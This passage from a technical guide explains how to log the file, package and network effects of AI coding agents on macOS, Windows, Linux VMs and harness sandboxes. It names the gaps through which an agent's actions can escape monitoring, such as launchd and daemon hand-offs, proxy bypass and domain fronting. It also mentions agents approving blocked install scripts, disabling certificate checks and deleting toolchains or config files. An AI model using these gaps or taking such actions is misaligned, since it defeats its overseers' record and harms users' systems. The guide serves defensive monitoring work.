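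If the kernel drops a `fork` message and the parent then exits, the script can lose that branch of the process tree. In a test that a developer described on Apple's forum, macOS gave an orphaned process the parent number 1, as Linux does. The `original_ppid` field keeps the first parent's number, but macOS may have since reused that number for another process.

Work done by a service is a larger gap. When an agent opens an application with `open`, the system service launchd starts it, so the application doesn't descend from the harness. The field that records the responsible process sometimes links the two. However, docs.rs' *endpoint-sec 0.5.0*, the documentation for a Rust library, warns that this field may contain the process itself if the responsible process has exited or never existed.

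macOS 27 adds a client that does this filtering in the system. Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)* describes it as limited to descendant processes. In Apple's *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*, a forum thread, what appears to be an Apple engineer gives agents as the main intended use. An ordinary client needs root and Full Disk Access because it can observe every user's files. A descendant client observes only operations by its own process and its descendants, so it needs neither.

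In one developer's tests, run in a virtual machine with SIP disabled, such clients received events from the whole process subtree. The entitlement still appears to be necessary. *Is there some tutorial for the new `es_new_descendants_client` function?* also notes that applications opened through launchd fall outside the function's scope.

### Event Tracing for Windows

Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) is the general event system that Windows components and applications use for diagnostics. Microsoft's *About Event Tracing* describes three roles. Providers produce events, controllers start and stop recording sessions and choose their providers, and consumers read the events from a log file or in real time.

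A session collects events in memory buffers and writes them to a log file or passes them on to a consumer. Windows can run 64 sessions at once, according to Microsoft's *Event Tracing Sessions*. Three kernel providers cover most of an agent's activity:

| Provider | Records | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-Process` | Process starts and exits, with the parent's number and the program's path | Command lines |
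| `Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-File` | File opens, writes, renames and deletions | The data written, and the path in many events |
| `Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-Network` | Process number, addresses, ports and amount of data | Host names and content |

An administrator can record all three with the built-in `logman` command, provided that `C:\trace` exists:

```
logman start agent -p Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-Process 0x10 0xff -o C:\trace\agent.etl -bs 1024 -nb 64 256 -ets
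logman update agent -p Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-File 0x1e90 0xff -ets
logman update agent -p Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-Network 0x30 0xff -ets
rem run the session, then:
logman stop agent -ets
tracerpt C:\trace\agent.etl -of XML -o C:\trace\agent.xml -summary C:\trace\summary.txt
```

The first hexadecimal number after each provider selects groups of events. For files, these are names, opens, writes, deletions, renames and new files. `-bs` sets the buffer size to 1,024 KB, and `-nb` allows between 64 and 256 buffers. `tracerpt` converts the log to XML.

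### Finding the path behind a file event

When a program opens a file, Windows creates a file object in kernel memory. Later events can identify the file by the address of that object instead of the path:

```
Create  FileObject=0xFFFFB50C1A2E4070  FileName=\Device\HarddiskVolume3\Users\ana\project\app.conf
Write   FileObject=0xFFFFB50C1A2E4070  IOSize=412
```

The recorder keeps a table that maps addresses to paths. It adds an entry for each `Create` event and looks up each write's address to find the file's path. It also has to translate a device name such as `\Device\HarddiskVolume3` into a drive letter such as `C:`. If a program opened the file before recording began, the table has no entry for it, so the session should start before the harness does.

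Windows reuses these addresses after files close, so a new `Create` event for the same address must replace the old entry. If ETW loses that event, the recorder may attribute a write to the wrong file with no sign of an error.

Like the eBPF tracers, ETW loses events when its buffers are full. Microsoft documents an `EventsLost` counter for these losses, and the `tracerpt` summary includes the total. More or larger buffers reduce the risk.

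### Sysmon and Process Monitor

Sysmon and Process Monitor are two Microsoft tools that produce records with readable paths, so their users don't have to match file objects themselves.

Sysmon runs as a service and writes selected events to the Windows event log. Its process events include the full command line and unique identifiers for the process and its parent. It can also log new files, deletions, DNS lookups and network connections, though network connection logging is off by default.

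Sysmon has no events for renames or ordinary writes to an existing file. If an agent runs effect 1 with a Windows version of `sed` that also uses a temporary file, Sysmon can log the creation of that file but not its rename to `app.conf`. It would also miss the line added to `~/.bashrc` in effect 5. However, it can keep copies of deleted files in an archive directory, so the contents of `scratch/` would be recoverable if the configuration included them.

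Sysmon was long a separate download. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026) presents it as a component of Windows, disabled by default. TurboGeek's *Windows 11 Now Has Built-In Sysmon* reports that it reached regular versions of Windows 11 in March 2026 with update KB5079473. Two commands enable it:

```
Dism /Online /Enable-Feature /FeatureName:Sysmon
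sysmon -i
```

Users who installed the downloaded version must remove it before using the built-in one. Techzine notes that the built-in version receives updates through Windows Update, which makes it easier to maintain on many company laptops.

Process Monitor is an interactive tool for examining a shorter period. It shows individual file, registry, process and network operations, each with its result and process. For a write it gives the path, position and length. It can therefore show the changes that Sysmon misses, but it doesn't save the data and its logs grow quickly. This command records to a file without opening the usual window:

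```
Procmon.exe /AcceptEula /Quiet /Minimized /BackingFile C:\trace\agent.pml
```

`Procmon.exe /Terminate` ends the recording. Sysmon is the better choice for a permanent record, while Process Monitor or ETW suits a session in which every write matters.

### Following one session on Windows

With an ETW log, the procedure is:

1. Start recording, then start the harness and note its process number and start time.
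2. Read the process events in order of time. Add a new process to the tree if its parent is already in the tree and was still running when the new process started.
3. When a process exits, mark its entry as ended, so that a later process with the same number doesn't inherit its place.
4. Select file and network events by the process number in their headers, and resolve the file objects to paths.
5. Check the count of lost events.

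When a parent process exits, Windows doesn't assign its children a new parent. Each child keeps the old parent's process ID, which Windows may already have given to an unrelated program. The recorder uses the times in steps 2 and 3 to avoid linking the child to that program. With Sysmon, it can instead follow the unique parent identifiers.

A program can also choose another process as the official parent when it starts a child. In the ETW event for the new process, the recorder should check both the header, which contains the ID of the process that actually started it, and the `ParentProcessID` field, which contains the ID of the chosen parent.

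On Windows, services also break the chain of parent processes that links a change to the agent. If an agent creates a scheduled task, the Task Scheduler service starts the program later. When an agent runs `msiexec`, the Windows Installer service does part of the work. File changes made through a memory mapping may appear only as later disk writes by the System process, with no record of which program made them.

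### Agents in a virtual machine on a laptop

An agent on a laptop may run its commands in a Linux virtual machine (VM), as with Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) 2 or Docker Desktop on a Mac. The Linux processes make system calls to the VM's own kernel, so Endpoint Security and ETW produce no events for those calls.

WSL 2 keeps each Linux distribution's files in a virtual disk, which appears in Windows as one large file. If the whole test script runs on that disk, Windows can detect writes to the virtual disk file, but not that `sed` changed `app.conf` or `rm` deleted `scratch/`. An ordinary software update would produce the same sort of writes.

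The host can record more when the VM works in a shared folder, such as `/mnt/c` in WSL or a Mac project directory attached to a container. In effect 7 on a Mac, Endpoint Security can report the Docker client's connection to its local socket and the creation of `out.txt` in the project. But the process listed in the file-creation event belongs to the virtualisation software, not the container. A Linux process number wouldn't identify the container's process on the host either, because the host numbers processes separately.

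The recorder therefore has to run inside the VM and use the Linux methods. The VM's kernel may lack Linux Audit or some eBPF features, so kernel support needs checking before a session. All WSL 2 distributions normally share one kernel, so an eBPF recorder with enough privileges in one may also observe containers that Docker Desktop runs in another.

An agent in WSL can also start Windows programs. The Windows log records these programs, but as descendants of a WSL process on the host, not of the Linux shell that requested them. A complete record therefore requires logs from both systems. The recorder can match entries by command line and time after measuring the difference between the two clocks, which can drift apart when the laptop sleeps.

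## Finding what package installers and global installs changed

Package installs are the least predictable commands that agents run routinely. A line such as `npm install axios` can add hundreds of files from packages that the installer selects only at run time. The installer may also run code from those packages. The recorders described so far can list the changes, but a harmful edit to one startup file is easy to miss among them. A recorder can find it by excluding the files that the package manager was supposed to install, then examining the rest.

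### What an installer runs

An installer first resolves dependencies, choosing a version of the requested package and of every package it needs, directly or indirectly. It downloads and unpacks them all, and may then run scripts or build code from any of them. Most packages accept a range of versions of their dependencies, so the same command can install different code on different days unless a lock file fixes the versions.

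A March 2026 attack on axios, a popular JavaScript library for HTTP requests, exploited each of these steps. According to *npm's defaults are bad* (Nesbitt, 2026), the attacker first published a clean version of a package named `plain-crypto-js`. Eighteen hours later, the attacker published a second version with a malicious payload, and then a compromised release of axios that listed the package as a dependency. Installing that release also installed `plain-crypto-js`, whose `postinstall` script put a remote-access trojan on the machine.

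Nesbitt's *Install script allowlists* (2026) surveys the code that package managers run. These are the installers an agent is most likely to use:

| Installer | Code that can run | Runs as | Usual place for the package's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm install -g` | Install scripts | The user | `lib/node_modules` and `bin` under npm's global prefix |
| `pip install` | Build code, for source packages | The user | The Python environment's `site-packages` and `bin` |
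| `cargo install` | Build scripts and procedural macros | The user | `~/.cargo/bin` |
| `apt install` | Maintainer scripts | Root | `/usr`, `/etc` and `/var` |
| `brew install` | The package's Ruby definition, including any post-install step | The user | Homebrew's prefix, such as `/opt/homebrew` |
| Script piped from the web into a shell | The whole script | The user, or root with `sudo` | Wherever the script chooses |

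The last column applies only to the package's own files. In general, the code can write wherever the account running it can.

### The new defaults for JavaScript packages

npm passes each install script to `/bin/sh`, with the package's folder as the working directory. If root runs npm, npm's *scripts* explains, the script runs as the owner of that folder. After `sudo npm install -g`, that can be root, so a recorder should cover `/root` as well as the user's home directory.

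npm ran these scripts by default for sixteen years, but most JavaScript package managers now block them:

| Package manager | Install scripts from dependencies |
|---|---|
| npm 11 | Run by default; later releases warn about unapproved ones |
| npm 12 (July 2026) | Skipped unless the user has allowed them |
| pnpm 10 (January 2025) | Blocked unless allowed |
| pnpm 11 (April 2026) | Blocked, and an unreviewed script makes the install fail |
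| Yarn 4.14 (April 2026) | Off unless enabled for a package |
| Bun | Run only for packages on an allow list, which includes a built-in selection |

GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) adds that npm 12 also blocks the automatic compilation of packages that contain a `binding.gyp` file. The security company Socket reports that attackers had already used such files to run code without declaring any install script. A scanner that looked only for `preinstall` and `postinstall` entries would have missed them.

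Many computers still have the old behaviour. According to ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts*, Node.js releases up to version 26 come with npm 11. A recorder should therefore store the output of `npm --version` with each session.

When npm 12 skips a script, it prints a warning and the install still succeeds. A package that needed the script to compile a component may fail much later. An agent trying to fix the failure could run `npm approve-scripts --all` followed by `npm rebuild`, which would run every skipped script. The scripts' effects would appear under a different tool call from the install.

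The block also doesn't apply to scripts in the project's own `package.json`, which the agent can usually edit. It doesn't stop a package from doing the same harm when someone runs the installed program, either.

pnpm 11 adds a delay. According to Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, it won't select a newly published version until the version is a day old. That would have protected pnpm users from the axios attack if the registry had removed the malicious release within a day.

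### Python, Rust, system packages and piped scripts

pip usually downloads a wheel, an archive that it only has to unpack. If no suitable wheel exists for the user's platform and Python version, pip downloads the source and runs the package's build code. The same command can therefore run a package's code on one laptop and not on another. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse source packages.

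A wheel can still cause code to run later. When Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in `site-packages` and normally executes any line that begins with `import`. A package can use such a file to run code in every later Python program in that environment, including programs that never import the package. Nesbitt also describes a flaw, fixed in pip 25.0, that let a malicious wheel overwrite part of pip and run code at the end of the install.

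Cargo, Rust's package manager, runs build scripts during `cargo build`, `cargo test` and `cargo run` as well as `cargo install`. Procedural macros also run code, inside the compiler. Cargo doesn't sandbox either one, and a user can't turn off a dependency's build script. Zhong and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that runs `cargo build` on a project with a malicious dependency, whose build script reads the user's SSH key and edits the shell configuration. A recorder that starts only when a command contains the word "install" would miss these actions.

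Debian packages can include scripts that run before and after installation and removal. Stapelberg (2019) counted 8,620 of them in Debian's source packages, excluding generated ones. The scripts run as root without a sandbox. According to dpkg's *deb-postinst*, a trigger can also run a package's post-installation script. For example, when another package adds manual pages, a trigger runs the `man-db` script, which updates the index. An event trace would show a process belonging to `man-db`, even though the agent had installed something else.

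Most Homebrew installs unpack a binary built on Homebrew's servers. Third-party repositories, known as taps, are riskier because loading one can run Ruby code with the user's privileges. By default, Homebrew requires users to trust them explicitly. A package can also define a post-install step, which may create configuration or data outside the package's directory.

Piping a downloaded script into a shell leaves the least information. The script's text goes straight from `curl` to the shell, so it isn't saved in the transcript or a file, and no package manager lists what it installed. Rust's installer works this way and normally edits shell startup files so that later sessions can find the new programs. A harness can at least save the script to disk before running it.

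### Effects 4 and 5, with and without the manifest

Suppose npm's global prefix is `/home/ana/.npm-global`, and `demo-tool.tgz` contains three files: `package.json`, `cli.js` and `postinstall.sh`. On npm 12, the script runs only if the user has allowed it. A global install has no project file to hold that approval, so the user gives it through the `--allow-scripts` option or a setting for their account.

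After the install, `npm ls -g` lists `demo-tool` and its version. It doesn't list the package's files or mention `~/.bashrc`. The archive provides a better manifest because it names every packaged file. The following commands compare that manifest with what changed on disk:

```bash
export LC_ALL=C
pkg=$(npm prefix -g)/lib/node_modules/demo-tool
inventory() {
  sudo find /home/ana /root /etc /usr /opt ! -type d \
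    -printf '%p\t%y %m %u %s %C@ %l\n' | sort
}

inventory > /var/tmp/before.txt
npm install -g ./demo-tool.tgz
inventory > /var/tmp/after.txt

comm -3 /var/tmp/before.txt /var/tmp/after.txt |
  sed 's/^\t//' | cut -f1 | sort -u > /var/tmp/changed.txt
tar -tzf demo-tool.tgz | sed "s|^package|$pkg|" |
  sort > /var/tmp/manifest.txt
comm -23 /var/tmp/changed.txt /var/tmp/manifest.txt
```

The `inventory` function prints each file's path, type, permissions, owner, size, change time and link target. The change time, `%C@`, is when the file's content or metadata last changed. Programs can't normally choose its value, so the comparison also catches an edit that keeps the file's size and restores its old modification time. The first `comm` command lists every path that is new, changed or missing, and the second removes the manifest's paths from that list.

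The result, with long names shortened, could be:

```
/home/ana/.bashrc
/home/ana/.npm-global/bin/demo-tool
/home/ana/.npm/_cacache/index-v5/...
/home/ana/.npm/_logs/2026-10-07T09_14_12_418Z-debug-0.log
```

The three packaged files are gone from the list. The second line is the link that lets the user run `demo-tool` as a command, and the next two are npm's cache and log. Only `~/.bashrc` needs an explanation. The inventory doesn't contain the old text, so finding the added line requires a snapshot or a copy from before the install:

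```bash
diff /var/tmp/bashrc.before ~/.bashrc
```

Legitimate tools also change startup files. pnpm's `setup` command, for instance, edits the shell configuration so that the shell can find globally installed programs. A reviewer has to read the changed line before concluding that it is an attack.

An event trace can link the edit to the package, which is most useful when one command installs a hundred packages. The shell that ran the script started in `demo-tool`'s folder, and npm sets the environment variables `npm_package_name` and `npm_lifecycle_event` for it. If the recorder reads `/proc/PID/environ` while the script is running, it can log that `demo-tool` changed the file during `postinstall`.

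### Using the method with other installers

The general procedure is:

1. Take a snapshot or an inventory of the whole home directory and the system directories.
2. Run the install and save a second snapshot or inventory.
3. List all the packages that the installer added, upgraded or removed, including dependencies.
4. Subtract the files in those packages' manifests.
5. Sort the remaining changes into caches, links and generated files, and review whatever doesn't fit.

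The manifests are in different places:

| Installer | List of packages | List of a package's files |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `npm ls -g --all` | The package archive |
| pip | `pip list` | `pip show -f NAME` |
| apt | `/var/log/apt/history.log` | `dpkg -L NAME` |
| Homebrew | `brew list` | `brew list NAME` |
| Cargo | `cargo install --list` | The same command, but only program names |
| Piped script | None | None |

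Subtracting individual files is safer than subtracting whole package folders. An install script may download a program into its own package's folder, and subtracting the folder would hide that program.

Subtraction by path also misses changes that an install script makes to a packaged file after npm unpacks it. The file's path is in the manifest, so subtraction removes it from the review list. Comparing hashes catches these changes. pip stores a hash for most installed files, and `dpkg --verify` checks a Debian package's files against stored checksums.

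Second, a file can be in the manifest and still be dangerous. A wheel's `.pth` file is in pip's list, and a Debian package can include a cron job in `/etc/cron.d`. The reviewer should look at any new file that runs automatically, whether or not the manifest includes it.

Deleted and replaced files deserve the same attention as new ones. In one of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the entire toolchain. Package managers can make this mistake easy, because removing one package may also remove others that depend on it. In another report, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with all the server configurations and access tokens. The new server's manifest wouldn't have listed that file. Among the study's incidents and exploits with a known scope, 15% involved harm to system files,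 which is a good reason to include `/etc` and `/usr` in the inventory.

### Caches, lock files, shims and search paths

Some leftovers from an install affect later commands even though they do nothing themselves.

Caches can contain thousands of files. npm keeps its cache in `~/.npm`, and Cargo stores downloaded packages under `~/.cargo/registry`. A reviewer can usually group cache changes into one line, but the record should keep them because a later install may use a cached package. The network log for that later session would then contain no download of the package.

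Project installs also change lock files such as `package-lock.json`. Reading these changes is often the quickest way to see what the installer selected, because each entry typically contains the exact version, the download address and a hash. In the axios case, comparing the lock file before and after the install would have shown `plain-crypto-js` as a new dependency. Global npm installs don't update the project's lock file, so effect 4 leaves no such entry.

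Version managers such as asdf let a user keep several versions of Node.js or Python and switch between them. asdf puts small scripts called shims in a directory on the search path, and each shim starts the selected version of a program. A new shim can change which program the command `python` starts without altering any existing copy of Python. asdf's plugins are also shell scripts that run as the user.

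A new entry in `PATH`, the list of directories where the shell looks for programs, can have the same result. The file comparison shows the added line but not which commands it affects. To find out, the recorder can run this before and after the install:

```bash
bash -ic 'type -a node npm python3 git'
```

The `-i` option makes bash read `~/.bashrc`, and `type -a` prints every match in the order the shell would try them. If the first match for `git` has changed from `/usr/bin/git` to a file in the home directory, later `git` commands will run that file instead. Startup files can contain harmful code, so it is safer to read any changes to them before running the second check.

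### Why uninstalling isn't enough

`npm uninstall -g demo-tool` reverses most of effect 4 by removing the package and its command link, but it leaves effect 5, the extra line in `~/.bashrc`. npm dropped uninstall scripts in version 7 because a package can be removed for many reasons and a script had no way to detect which one applied. If the leftover line refers to the deleted program, every new shell may print an error.

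Debian packages have removal scripts, but these reverse only the changes their author anticipated. `apt remove` normally leaves configuration files in place, and `apt purge` deletes the ones the package manager tracks. Dependencies usually stay until someone runs `apt autoremove`. By contrast, removing one global package in pnpm 11 also removes any others installed in the same group.

Uninstalling also doesn't restore what the install replaced. If version 1.2 of `demo-tool` was already present and the agent installed version 2.0, uninstalling leaves the user with neither. Reinstalling 1.2 may not produce the same result, because the installer may choose newer versions of its dependencies. Restoring the earlier state requires the old files and the package manager's old database. If you restore the files in `/usr` but not `/var/lib/dpkg`, dpkg will still list the new package as installed.

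## Recording outbound network connections

A recorder has to capture the upload in effect 6 as it happens, because `curl` leaves nothing on disk when it sends `app.conf` to `upload.example`. The kernel can provide the process that made the connection and the numeric address it connected to. A proxy, which passes traffic between the command and the internet, can provide the host name and sometimes the whole request.

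### Four records of one upload

Suppose `curl` connects directly. A kernel tracer such as Tetragon could produce this record, shown here in simplified form:

```
09:14:13.102 pid=4398 /usr/bin/curl 192.168.1.20:51514 -> 192.0.2.40:443
```

The record identifies the process and the server's address, and port 443 suggests HTTPS. But if the address belongs to a content delivery network, thousands of unrelated sites may share it.

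A log from the local DNS server, which translates names into addresses, adds the name:

```
09:14:13.087 query[A] upload.example from 127.0.0.1
09:14:13.098 reply upload.example is 192.0.2.40
```

The recorder can match DNS queries to connections by address and time, though the match is a guess if several names lead to the same address. Some connections may have no matching query in the log, because the program reused a stored answer or sent its query over HTTPS to a different server. Queries are worth logging even when no connection follows, because a program can smuggle data out inside the names it looks up.

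Now suppose `curl` uses a proxy. It sends the proxy a `CONNECT` request with the host name and port. The proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted data in both directions:

```
09:14:13.118 127.0.0.1:51514 CONNECT upload.example:443 sent=1871 received=4120
```

The byte counts would reveal a large upload, but `app.conf` is only 412 bytes, so this line could equally come from an ordinary page request. With a proxy, the kernel event for `curl` contains the proxy's address instead of the server's, and the proxy looks up the server's name.

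The client supplies the host name in this line, so the name can be misleading. Anthropic warns that code may use domain fronting, in which a program asks the proxy for an allowed host and then, inside the encrypted connection, requests a different site on the same network.

A proxy that decrypts the traffic can record the request itself:

```
09:14:13.131 127.0.0.1:51514 POST https://upload.example/ 200 OK
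  form field "f", filename "app.conf": debug=true ...
  response: {"id": "7f3a"}
```

This is the only one of the four records that shows that the command sent `app.conf`. It also saves the response, which the test script discards with `-o /dev/null`. mitmproxy, a free proxy of this kind, prints each request's method, address, status and response size, and its `-w` option saves the full contents to a file. The saved file can include passwords and access tokens, so other users and the agent shouldn't be able to read it.

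### Sending traffic through the proxy

The simplest method is to start the command with `HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:3128` in its environment. Child processes inherit the variable, and the user doesn't need root. According to Anthropic, curl, npm and Git over HTTPS use such variables, while plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore them. A program that ignores or removes the variable connects directly, so the proxy doesn't record the connection.

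A firewall rule works even if a program ignores proxy settings. SANS Internet Storm Center gives a Linux rule that redirects all traffic from one user account to a proxy port, which suits an agent with its own account. The proxy must run under a different account, or the rule would redirect the proxy's own connections back to it. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* describes another option, `mitmproxy --mode local:curl`, which captures one program's traffic without proxy settings. That mode would miss the other programs an agent starts, so a session record should use `--mode local`, which captures traffic from the whole computer.

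A separate network namespace gives stronger coverage. The one below has no connection to the outside network. Its only link to the proxy is a Unix socket, a special file through which local processes exchange data. The example assumes that a proxy is already listening on port 3128:

```bash
socat UNIX-LISTEN:/var/tmp/proxy.sock,fork TCP:127.0.0.1:3128 &

sudo ip netns add agent
sudo ip -n agent link set lo up
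sudo ip netns exec agent sudo -Hu ana \
  socat TCP-LISTEN:3128,bind=127.0.0.1,fork UNIX-CONNECT:/var/tmp/proxy.sock &
sudo ip netns exec agent sudo -Hu ana \
  env HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:3128 bash setup.sh
```

The first `socat` relays data from the socket to the proxy. The second runs inside the namespace and makes the socket available there as port 3128. Every program the script starts is in the same namespace, so one that ignores `HTTPS_PROXY` fails with an error such as "Network is unreachable", and the proxy doesn't log the attempt. Recording failed attempts requires kernel events or a system-call trace. Wu and colleagues use a system-call trace for this in CAPER.

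Services outside the namespace remain a way around the proxy, since the Docker daemon can start a container with its own network connection.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, handles programs that ignore proxy variables better. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that the sandbox passes outbound connections to a supervisor process, which checks them against a policy. Database clients can therefore connect if the policy allows it.

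### Decrypting HTTPS

When `curl` opens an HTTPS connection to `upload.example`, it checks that the server's certificate is for that name and signed by a certificate authority it trusts. A decrypting proxy creates a certificate for the same name, signs it with its own authority, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. `curl` accepts this certificate only if it trusts the proxy's authority.

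Tools look for trusted authorities in different places. OpenShell creates an authority for each sandbox and sets these variables:

| Variable | Programs that use it |
|---|---|
| `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` | curl |
| `GIT_SSL_CAINFO` | Git over HTTPS |
| `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` | Node.js programs, including npm |
| `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` | Python programs that use the `requests` library |
| `SSL_CERT_FILE` | Many programs that use OpenSSL |
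| `DENO_CERT` | Deno |

`NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` adds a certificate authority to the default list, but curl's variable replaces the list, so curl's file must also include the ordinary authorities if the proxy passes some connections through without decrypting them. Java programs normally use a separate certificate store. If a tool doesn't trust the proxy, its command fails, and an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks with `curl -k`.

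Some applications use certificate pinning, accepting only particular certificates or keys. mitmproxy's *Ignoring Domains* lists Windows Update and Apple's App Store among the software that fails under interception. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, the choices are to exempt the host or patch the application. Servers that require a client certificate also need an exemption, because the proxy doesn't have the client's private key. The recorder still gets the name, time and byte counts for an exempted host. Reading the text inside the TLS library, as AgentSight does with model traffic, avoids the certificate problem but works only with libraries the tracer recognises.

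### Finding the process behind a proxy record

The proxy's record of the upload starts with `127.0.0.1:51514`, the address and port of `curl`'s end of the connection. The kernel event for the same connection contains that port and the process number:

```
kernel  09:14:13.102  pid=4398 curl  127.0.0.1:51514 -> 127.0.0.1:3128
proxy   09:14:13.118  127.0.0.1:51514  CONNECT upload.example:443
```

The recorder joins the two by source port, and also by time because the kernel reuses port numbers. It can then follow the process tree from `curl` to the tool call. The join requires a kernel event that includes the source port. Tetragon's `tcp_connect` hook runs after the kernel has chosen the port, so it can report the port number. An Audit record of `connect` contains only the destination.

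A relay breaks the match, as in the namespace example, where the connection to the proxy comes from the outer `socat`'s port, not `curl`'s. The recorder would then have to match each step separately. OpenShell avoids this by identifying the program itself. In the format documented in NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, the upload would appear as `ALLOWED /usr/bin/curl(58) -> upload.example:443`, where 58 is the process number. The matching HTTP line has the method and URL but no process number, so simultaneous requests to one host can still be hard to tell apart.

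Connection reuse also makes it harder to match a request to a command. A program can send many requests over one connection, so the kernel reports one event while a decrypting proxy logs dozens of requests. This matters little for a single `npm install`, because all the requests belong to the same command. But if a development server keeps running across tool calls, the port identifies the server but not the call that triggered a request. SSH can also share connections if the user has turned on that feature, so a second `git push` may use the connection that the first one opened.

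A harness can reduce the uncertainty by giving each tool call its own proxy user name:

```bash
HTTPS_PROXY=http://call17:x@127.0.0.1:3128 bash setup.sh
```

Most tools that use the variable send the name to the proxy, which can log it with the request. The label passes through relays unchanged. A background process keeps the label of the call that started it, and a hostile program can change the label, so the kernel events remain necessary as a check.

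### What harness sandboxes log

Claude Code's shell sandbox is off by default. When it is on, commands on Linux run in a network namespace much like the one above, and on macOS the system blocks all connections except those to the sandbox's proxy. The list of allowed domains starts empty, so in an interactive session with manual approval, the command in effect 6 would wait while Claude Code asked the user about `upload.example`. Answering "Yes" allows that host for the rest of the session, so a second upload to it wouldn't prompt the user.

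If the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code includes the host's name in the command's result, so the name appears in the transcript. To log allowed traffic, Anthropic's documentation directs users to run their own proxy and enter its port in the sandbox settings. Claude Code's domain rules and prompts then stop applying to traffic sent to that proxy, so the proxy must also do the filtering. Alternatively, setting `HTTPS_PROXY` for Claude Code keeps the domain rules and forwards allowed connections to the user's proxy. That proxy would receive connections from the harness rather than from `curl`, so source ports couldn't be used to identify the command.

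The sandbox doesn't cover the harness's own web tools, hooks or local MCP servers. Docker commands don't work inside it, and exempting them from the sandbox also exempts them from the proxy. Git over SSH goes through the proxy on Linux but fails on macOS.

Codex CLI gives commands no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Setting `network_access = true` gives them unrestricted direct access. The separate `network_proxy` feature sends that traffic through a proxy with domain rules, but has no effect when network access is off. In Codex's cloud version, setup scripts have full internet access before the agent starts, while the agent itself has none by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. A log that begins with the agent's first command would miss anything those scripts uploaded.

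Codex can export its logs through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring data, but this is also off by default. OpenAI (2026) lists the proxy's allow and deny decisions among the exported events and describes using Codex logs to investigate alerts from other security software. The proxy's README, republished in Docs.rs' *zerobox-network-proxy*, lists each event's fields as time, host, port, method, client address, decision, and optionally the conversation's identifier. The events omit the URL's path and query by design. For effect 6, they would show that Codex allowed a connection to `upload.example`, but not which file `curl` sent or whether the upload succeeded. The README doesn't specify whether the client address includes the source port, which the recorder would need to identify the process.

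OpenShell logs both allowed and denied connections but keeps only the three most recent daily files, so anyone who needs a longer record must copy the files elsewhere. Docker's agent sandboxes also use a filtering proxy. Docker's *Network policies* states that the sandboxes block protocols other than HTTP and HTTPS, and Docker's *Policies* describes the `sbx policy log` command, which lists the hosts each sandbox has contacted.

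### Changes on other computers

A download mainly affects the local disk, so restoring a snapshot can undo it. Wu and colleagues argue that CAPER could allow access to package registries for this reason. A `git push`, a published package or an API call changes something on another computer, and restoring local files doesn't reverse that change.

The HTTP method helps distinguish reads from changes, since programs normally use `GET` to read and `POST`, `PUT`, `PATCH` or `DELETE` to make changes. The Codex proxy has a limited mode that permits only `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`. But a `GET` request can carry stolen data in its URL, and `git fetch` over HTTPS uses `POST` although it only downloads. For Git, the path is a better indicator, because a fetch posts to `git-upload-pack` and a push posts to `git-receive-pack`. These names describe the server's side of the transfer.

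Since no local record can reverse a remote change, the log has to contain enough for someone to repair it by hand:

| Action | What to record | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| `git push` | Remote, branch, old and new commit | Push the old commit back, or add a commit that reverses the change |
| `npm publish` | Registry, package, version | Withdraw or deprecate the version and publish a corrected one |
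| API call that creates an issue | Issue number and URL | Close or delete the issue |
| API call that edits or deletes an object | Object identifier and previous content | Recreate the old content |
| Upload in effect 6 | URL, file hash, identifier in the response | Ask for deletion and replace any passwords in the file |

Some of these repairs are only partial. Other people may already have fetched the commit or installed the package, and whoever received the upload may keep a copy.

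`git push` usually prints the old and new commit hashes in shortened form, for example `a1b2c3d..e4f5a6b main -> main`. A decrypting proxy can read the full hashes at the start of the request. Over SSH, the proxy can record only the host, port and byte counts, but `git reflog show origin/main` normally lists recent pushes from the local repository. If a forced push replaced a colleague's commit that was never on this computer, the old hash isn't enough to recover the content, which has to come from the colleague or the server.

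The log should also identify the account that made the change, since the repair may need the same permissions. It can store the account name and a hash of the access token instead of the token itself. An optional Claude Code feature can help by giving commands a placeholder, which the sandbox's proxy replaces with the real token in outbound requests.

A new object's identifier comes in the server's response, which may never arrive. If the connection breaks after a program sends a `POST`, the server may or may not have carried out the request. The recorder should therefore log the request before the response comes back and mark the outcome as unknown. If it stays unknown, someone has to check the server before retrying, because a retry could create a duplicate.

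Edits and deletions are harder to repair because the response often doesn't include the old content. A decrypting proxy could hold a `DELETE` request, fetch the object with a `GET`, save the result and then let the deletion proceed. That works only if the service offers a matching read request and the account has permission to use it.

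## Following effects carried out by background services

A recorder that follows the agent's process tree misses effects 7 and 8, because daemons outside the tree carry them out. In effect 7, the Docker client sends its daemon a message over a Unix socket. The kernel delivers the bytes but doesn't link the sender to what the receiver does next. In effect 8, the message is a file, and the cron daemon acts on it an hour later.

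### Effect 7, from the client to the file

On a standard Linux installation, effect 7 goes through these steps:

1. The script's shell starts `docker` as process 4402, which connects to `/var/run/docker.sock`.
2. The client asks the daemon to create a container. The daemon replies with the container's ID, and the client asks it to start the container.
3. The daemon passes the job to containerd, another background service. A helper process starts the container's `sh` in new namespaces, with the project directory attached at `/work`.
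4. `sh` opens `/work/out.txt` and writes to it. On the host, this file is `/home/ana/project/out.txt`.
5. The daemon returns the exit code over the socket, and `docker` exits with the same code.

A tracer on the shell records only the client's side:

```
4402 connect(5, {sa_family=AF_UNIX, sun_path="/var/run/docker.sock"}, 23) = 0
4402 write(5, "POST /v1.51/containers/create HTTP/1.1\r\n"..., 1893) = 1893
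```

With the earlier setting of `-s 200`, `strace` cuts off most of the request. A higher limit would include its main part:

```json
{"Image": "alpine",
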